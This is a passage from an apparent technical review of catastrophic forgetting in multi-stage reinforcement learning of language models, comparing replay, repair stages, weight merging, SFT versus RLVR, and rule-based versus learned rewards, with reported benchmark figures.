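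The repair stage requires keeping every checkpoint, while replay needs only the latest one and the old prompts. But the number of replay steps grows quickly as subjects are added. For K subjects with seven steps each, the total is 7K(K − 1)/2, which is 70 for five subjects and 315 for ten. A repair stage with seven steps per subject would need 35 and 70, respectively. Replay at the higher rate lowered the score on the newest subject, and the repair stage did too in most cases.

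Qiu also tried merging the experts' weights with no further training. The best merges beat every trained model by more than three points, provided all five experts were still available. But all the experts were small modifications of the same model, which is the most favourable case for merging.

### Does this contradict the single-skill results?

The single-skill studies found that RLVR causes less forgetting than SFT. These multi-stage experiments don't test that claim, because none of them runs the same sequence with SFT. Lai and colleagues did run both methods on the same sequence, and SFT caused far more forgetting. The newer experiments do count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills regardless of the order of training or the rewards used.

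The type of reward explains some of the pattern. The worst losses mostly occur when training moves between a skill scored by a rule and one scored by a learned model, in either direction. RLHF damaged instruction following in Nemotron-Cascade, and rule-based mathematics training damaged chat in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. When one rule-based stage follows another, the losses are usually small. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in one environment after another, including online shopping, web search and household tasks. The environments supplied the rewards. They report good gains in the new environments with "minimal upstream forgetting".

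Reinforcement learning on one skill sometimes lowers a model's scores on others. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on a simulated grid world, its score on the shopping task fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics, then chat, then rule-based instruction following, and its mathematics average fell from 60.0 to 0.9. Its average on knowledge and logic tests rose from 30.8 to 35.3 in the same stage, so the model may have stopped giving mathematics answers in a form the scorer could read.

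The single-skill studies may also have missed losses of this kind, because few of their benchmarks measure the quality of open-ended replies. Mathematics training lowered Llama's chat average from 29.2 to −0.1 but raised its average on knowledge and logic tests from 21.5 to 28.8, so a retention suite made up only of such tests would have shown an improvement.
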